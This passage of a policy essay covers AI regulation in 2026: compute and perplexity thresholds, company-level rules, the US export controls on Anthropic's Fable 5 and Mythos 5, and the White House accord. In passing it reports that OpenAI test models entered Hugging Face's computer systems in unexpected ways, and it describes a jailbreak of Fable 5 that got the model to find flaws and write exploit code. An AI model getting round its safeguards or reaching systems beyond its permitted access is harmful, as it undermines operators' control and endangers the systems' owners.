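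Because of the exclusion, a company needed a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in a controlled country but not to publish them to the whole world. Officials presumably trusted that no company would give away a model that had cost it hundreds of millions of dollars just to avoid applying for a licence. That was a reasonable assumption for most developers, but the rule would not have stopped a company whose business plan was to publish its weights.

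On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule and told officials not to enforce it. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by ranking them in a second tier. These complaints were mostly about chips. Because companies never had to comply, there is no experience of licensing model weights under 4E091 to compare with the years of encryption licensing.

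### Fixed numbers and changing models

A compute threshold has the main virtue of the old 40-bit limit, which is that a company can usually tell which side of the line its product is on. Compute is harder for officials to check, however. They could test an encryption product with sample data and a known key, but nobody can determine a model's exact training compute by examining the finished model. Regulators therefore depend on the developer's records, and most developers keep the figure secret from competitors.

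The number is also somewhat arbitrary in both cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan found no evidence in the technical literature that models become especially likely to cause catastrophes at 10²⁶ operations. Supporters of SB 1047 defended the figure as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4.

Compute thresholds become outdated in two ways, whereas key-length thresholds did so in only one, as attacks became easier. First, as chips get cheaper, more companies can exceed the compute threshold with models that are no longer remarkable. California's legislators noticed this while considering SB 1047 and added a condition that training must have cost more than $100 million. Second, better algorithms let developers build strong models below the threshold. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate,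 a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train can be matched with 10²⁵ after about 27 months.

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations, some considerably less. As backslashN points out, the total includes training after pretraining. Some of these models advanced the state of the art. Nesov adds that the statement is consistent with the company's very strongest models having used more. Even so, the 10²⁶ threshold missed a good part of the next generation of models it was supposed to identify.

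凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes McCandlish's argument that a rule based only on a 10²⁶ threshold would miss some capable models, and that reliance on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. On the eight-month estimate, lowering the threshold by a factor of ten would delay the same problem by a little over two years.

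More computing can make a model stronger after training as well as during it. Late in 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and does better the longer it works. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. The extra computing happens each time a customer asks a question, so a count of training operations doesn't include it. An encryption key, by contrast, did not get stronger after it was sold.

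Setting the threshold too low has milder consequences for AI than it did for encryption. A product with a 41-bit key could become harder to sell abroad, whereas a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations can still go on sale once its developer has published the required documents. Companies therefore have less reason to build a worse product to stay under the limit. But failing to cover a dangerous model matters more for AI, since the rules are meant to give officials early notice of such models.

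### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested measuring how well a model learned instead of how much work went into it. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's internal scores for successive models on a measure called perplexity and proposed it as a basis for shared safety standards. To calculate it, a tester gives the model text it has never seen and notes the probability pᵢ that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens:

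log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative natural log of the probability a model gives the right token. If that probability is always one in four, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. Researchers also call the natural log of perplexity "pretraining loss".

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity, on OpenAI's own scale, reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposed that developers commit not to cross shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, endorsed limits that would loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants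 limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say what the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Perplexity avoids one weakness of compute thresholds, because it reflects gains from more efficient algorithms. An outside body could in principle test a model on secret text without seeing the developer's accounts. But scores from different companies are hard to compare. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 600 on the same page. If one splits the page into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 2.0 and 1.5, even though they predict the page equally well. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing raw scores would put Anthropic much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied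 that adjusting for this was easy. Dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but scores would still depend on the choice of test text.

Reinforcement learning is harder to allow for, because perplexity only describes the model as it stands after pretraining. By OpenAI's own figures, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, though users of both can tell how much the models had improved (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a similar example in GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on an index of general ability.

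Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this a central objection on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. A company held at a pretraining limit could also look for better training methods meanwhile, then move ahead quickly once the limit rose.

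The score is fairly easy to game. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would appear weaker than it was because it would predict ordinary text slightly worse. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, though weaker than other ways of slowing development. Pachocki himself acknowledged several of the difficulties, including that nobody knows how low the score can go.

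Anthropic has an interest in this dispute because a crude version of the limit would restrict it before OpenAI. The objection about reinforcement learning is still valid, and OpenAI's graph is the best evidence for it. A perplexity limit is probably less useful as the only trigger than alongside direct tests of dangerous abilities, such as the simulated network attacks that the British and American institutes run.

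### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that any property of a model will work well for long as a trigger for regulation, because developers combine several models with other software and the danger may come from the combination. They want the law to cover large developers as organisations, for instance any company whose annual spending on AI research or computing exceeds a certain amount. American law already regulates banks and insurers in this way because their products change too fast for product rules to keep up.

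The duties would concern how the company works as well as what it releases. A developer might have to guard its unpublished algorithms, watch for employees who could sabotage safety systems, and tell the government what it learns about its models' behaviour. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this reporting as the main purpose for now, because experts disagree about which dangers are real. The duties would also cover models still in testing, like the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's systems.

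Anthropic illustrates the difference. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Almost any spending trigger would cover Anthropic, but most of its models this year stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

Entity-based regulation works less well if a dangerous model comes from a small company. Distillation and better algorithms both make it cheaper to match last year's best models, and a rule that covers five or ten firms would not apply to such a developer until it grew. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for other kinds of rule alongside theirs, and the obvious addition would be a model-level rule to cover developers that theirs misses.

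Company size can also be hard to define. A threshold based on total computing spending would count the cost of answering customers' questions, so it could cover a cloud provider or a heavy user of AI that trains nothing dangerous. One based on research spending would require officials to decide what counts as research. California and New York use revenue, which accountants already measure, but a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell has no revenue. A firm might also divide itself into smaller ones, which is why California adds up the revenue of affiliated companies. These problems seem easier to solve than the problem of defining training compute, partly because tax and securities law have dealt with similar ones for decades.

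### Arguments for and against model-level rules

Rules on models and developers affect few companies, and those companies have lawyers, engineers and money. If a developer finds and fixes a fault in a model, every hospital and school that uses the model benefits without having to do its own testing. Officials can also act before a model is released, and can look for dangers, such as deception, that do not depend on any particular use.

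The main burden of regulating models and their developers falls on harmless uses. A model trained to refuse questions about software flaws will also refuse them from a hospital's IT department, and people who only want a staff rota pay part of the cost of testing. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 add little to this burden. A law requiring companies to remove an ability would add much more, as Moonshot found when it tried to separate hacking from programming.

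Safety also depends on the system a model runs in. The same model is less dangerous in a chat window than in an agent that holds passwords and can run programs overnight, and testing before release cannot cover every system that customers will build with it. The EU's incident reporting partly addresses this because it continues after the model goes on sale.

Rules on developers are weakest for open-weight models made abroad. The EU can require a Chinese company to test a model before offering it in Europe, and can fine the company, but neither power covers private copies of the published weights. Rules on American developers alone can hold back an ability at most until foreign open models match it.

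## US government control of model releases since June 2026

California and New York require developers to publish information about their strongest models but let them choose their customers. In June 2026 the federal government began to influence that choice. It used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models three days after their release, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit a new model to approved customers. The administration calls the arrangements it has since made with the companies voluntary.

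### The June letters

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

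At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its main demand, that Anthropic apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own engineers, because export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches.

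Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models in a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

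| From | Customers who could use Fable 5 | Customers who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small group of security partners |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | Listed US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The general public, with tighter safeguards | Listed US organisations, with talks about adding others |

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. The company promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

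### The legal basis

The Commerce Department normally controls a product by adding it to a public list. It can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect without public consultation. Officials had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications.

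Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The second is an end-use rule, which allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities give concern about this risk some factual basis. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

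It is also doubtful whether a customer who asks a model a question receives an export. The department's export bureau said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

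The government could argue that giving access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a foreign laboratory could distil the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Export law does not treat giving a program's object code to a foreigner in the United States as a controlled release, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers a controlled release.

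Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some items for carrying out cyberattacks are controlled, so some of the model's answers might themselves count as exports. That would support blocking dangerous answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop them. The company and the government disagreed about whether they could be.

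Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

### What the government made public

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers describing a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised it with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation.

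Anthropic said that the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When the company gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could write it, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep this particular ability from anyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but others can easily repeat the tests. The government could still have worried that a small hole in the safeguards meant larger ones remained. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) itself predicts that somebody will eventually find a general way around any model's safeguards.

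Outsiders could not settle the matter because the government published so little. In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick gave no details of the security concern and did not say which military intelligence uses the models made possible. The letter became public on 16 June only because Bloomberg published it. The department gave no criteria that other developers could use to predict when they might receive a similar letter, whereas software companies in the 1990s could at least read the 1992 conditions. Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had resolved the concerns by the end of the month.

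### A user rule without a way to sort users

The June order restricted people based on who they were, regardless of how they used the model. It banned a Canadian office using Fable 5 for legal work on the same terms as a Chinese spy. The 1998 encryption rules also depended on the customer, but they named the countries and kinds of organisation that could have strong encryption. Lutnick's first letter made no exceptions, even for close allies.

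Software companies in the 1990s often could not trace their final customers, and Anthropic faced a similar difficulty. It has an account for each customer, but an account does not show citizenship. According to a sponsored post on the website of ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, a limit based on location would have been easier to apply than one based on nationality. But a location limit would have missed foreigners in the United States, whom the order specifically covered.

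Anthropic could withdraw its models everywhere within hours, which no seller of encryption software could do. This made the order immediately effective and far broader than its wording, because Americans lost access too.

The settlement looks more like the old encryption market, in which many American companies sold everybody the 40-bit version of their products. After 1 July, foreigners and Americans used the same version of Fable 5, with tighter limits than before. Anthropic's limits are at least aimed at hacking, whereas a 40-bit key weakened the protection of everything it encrypted.

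### Reactions in other countries and in the industry

Businesses and government departments in allied countries lost the models without warning, and most had no claim under their contracts. Some companies had built Fable 5 into their daily operations, which stopped mid-task. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

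*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes three alternatives that competitors offered within days. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the open model whose hacking skills British testers later measured, and advertised that anyone in any country could download it. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

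Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three announcements as responses to the order. But the order can have affected only their timing and advertising, because a model like GLM-5.2 can't be trained overnight. The loss of trust is harder to measure and may matter more. Graylin and Rosenwasser also warn about the effect on staff, since foreign-born people make up as much as 70% of the technical staff at some leading American laboratories. A lasting ban of this kind would bar many of the engineers who build a model from using it, including people who might repair its safeguards.

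Objections also came from inside the United States. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to him about a "significant new application" of export powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

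Ten days before the first letter, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities, known in the order as "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

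Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to show their models to the Commerce Department before release. The June order added a joint choice of early customers and a threshold based on what a model can do. Testing ability directly avoids the weaknesses of counting training compute, but developers don't know what to aim for when the test is secret. The order also contains a rule on misuse, which directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

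The framework did not yet exist when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked the company to release it first to a small set of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the government's first such request before a launch. About 20 companies received the model on 26 June (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave its views on them (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

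OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it agreed because this seemed the quickest route to a general release, and that such a process should not become the "long-term default". The White House cleared the wider launch after technical tests, and OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

### The September accord

On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The administration called the accord "morally binding" and left room for later legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald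 Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same date. The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), as OpenAI's test models did at Hugging Face.

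These commitments concern how companies work, so they resemble the entity-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but they have no legal force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

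### Voluntary cooperation or licensing

The government's case that none of this is licensing rests partly on the June order, which states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The vice president presented the September accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Kessler told Congress he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". The restrictions were also short, lasting just under three weeks for Fable 5 and about two weeks for GPT-5.6.

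Critics focus on what happens when a company declines. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration and co-author of the proposal to regulate companies, calls it an informal licensing system without consistent rules. Others object that companies have no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal, so officials could favour one developer over another. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already hostile because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

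Both descriptions are partly right. The clause that disclaims licensing limits only the order's section on releases. Another clause preserves every power departments already have by law, so Lutnick could send his letter ten days later without contradicting the order. From 12 June to 30 June, Anthropic needed a licence in the ordinary sense. OpenAI received only a request, but it knew what had just happened to Anthropic. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Even after the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on which other organisations could have Mythos 5.

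The US system is voluntary in form but close to licensing in practice for the few companies whose models are best at hacking. The encryption rules were more burdensome but better documented. The government could report that it had refused 13 encryption licences in the 1998 financial year, whereas a request to delay a model need not appear in any statistics. China's system is openly compulsory. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that developers there must pass a security assessment before releasing a model to the public, and that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025.

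In its statement on the June order, Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that Congress sets out a fair process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the standards.

### Checking who the customer is

A provider that knew its users' nationalities could have obeyed Lutnick's letter without cutting off Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to assess whether they need controls that establish users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Days after the order, Anthropic changed its privacy terms to allow it to ask users for proof of identity, according to the ISACA post.

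Officials and companies checked the organisations on the Mythos 5 list and the first 20 or so users of GPT-5.6, which was practical because there were few of them. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. Asking each of them for a passport would be expensive, create a large store of sensitive documents and drive some customers to open models that can be used without identification.

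A customer's ownership is harder to check than its identity. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as probably linked to China's army. Supplying them was legal because export law on AI does not restrict a subsidiary merely because of its parent. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) compares this gap with the record of controls on spyware, software that secretly reads a target's phone.

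In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that also coordinates encryption controls, agreed to restrict exports of spyware. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the rules loosely. The Atlantic Council's study of the market from 1992 to 2024 found that sellers set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid any one country's controls. The Israeli company QuaDream, for instance, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted its sales. Investors also moved money across borders, which made it hard to tell who owned a company, and founders and staff moved to new firms when their old ones attracted attention.

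The parallel is imperfect because the spyware sellers were trying to escape the controls, while the leading American AI companies have mostly cooperated and it is their customers who route purchases through Singapore. An AI provider can also close an account after the sale, as OpenAI did when it suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation. A spyware seller that wants the business has no reason to do this. In both cases, though, a rule that lists companies or countries is out of date as soon as a listed company registers a new subsidiary.

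The Atlantic Council wants providers to identify the ultimate owners of their business customers and resellers, and governments to track the people who run restricted companies as well as the companies' names. It also wants cooperation with allies, because rules that apply only to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google achieve little if other suppliers fill the gap. These measures would make evasion slower and more expensive, but would do less to stop customers who lie about themselves from the start. Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange nearly 29 million messages with its models. That averages about 1,160 messages per account, a volume that a busy honest customer could also reach.

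Verifying who a customer is doesn't establish what they intend to do. A verified security company may employ someone who attacks a network without permission, and a foreign hospital may only want to repair its own network. Verification works best when the provider also monitors what the customer does. User-based control therefore looks workable for a model like Mythos 5, which has a short list of organisations that accept checks and monitoring, but not for a general product like Fable 5, where the provider has to rely mainly on limiting what the model will do for anyone.
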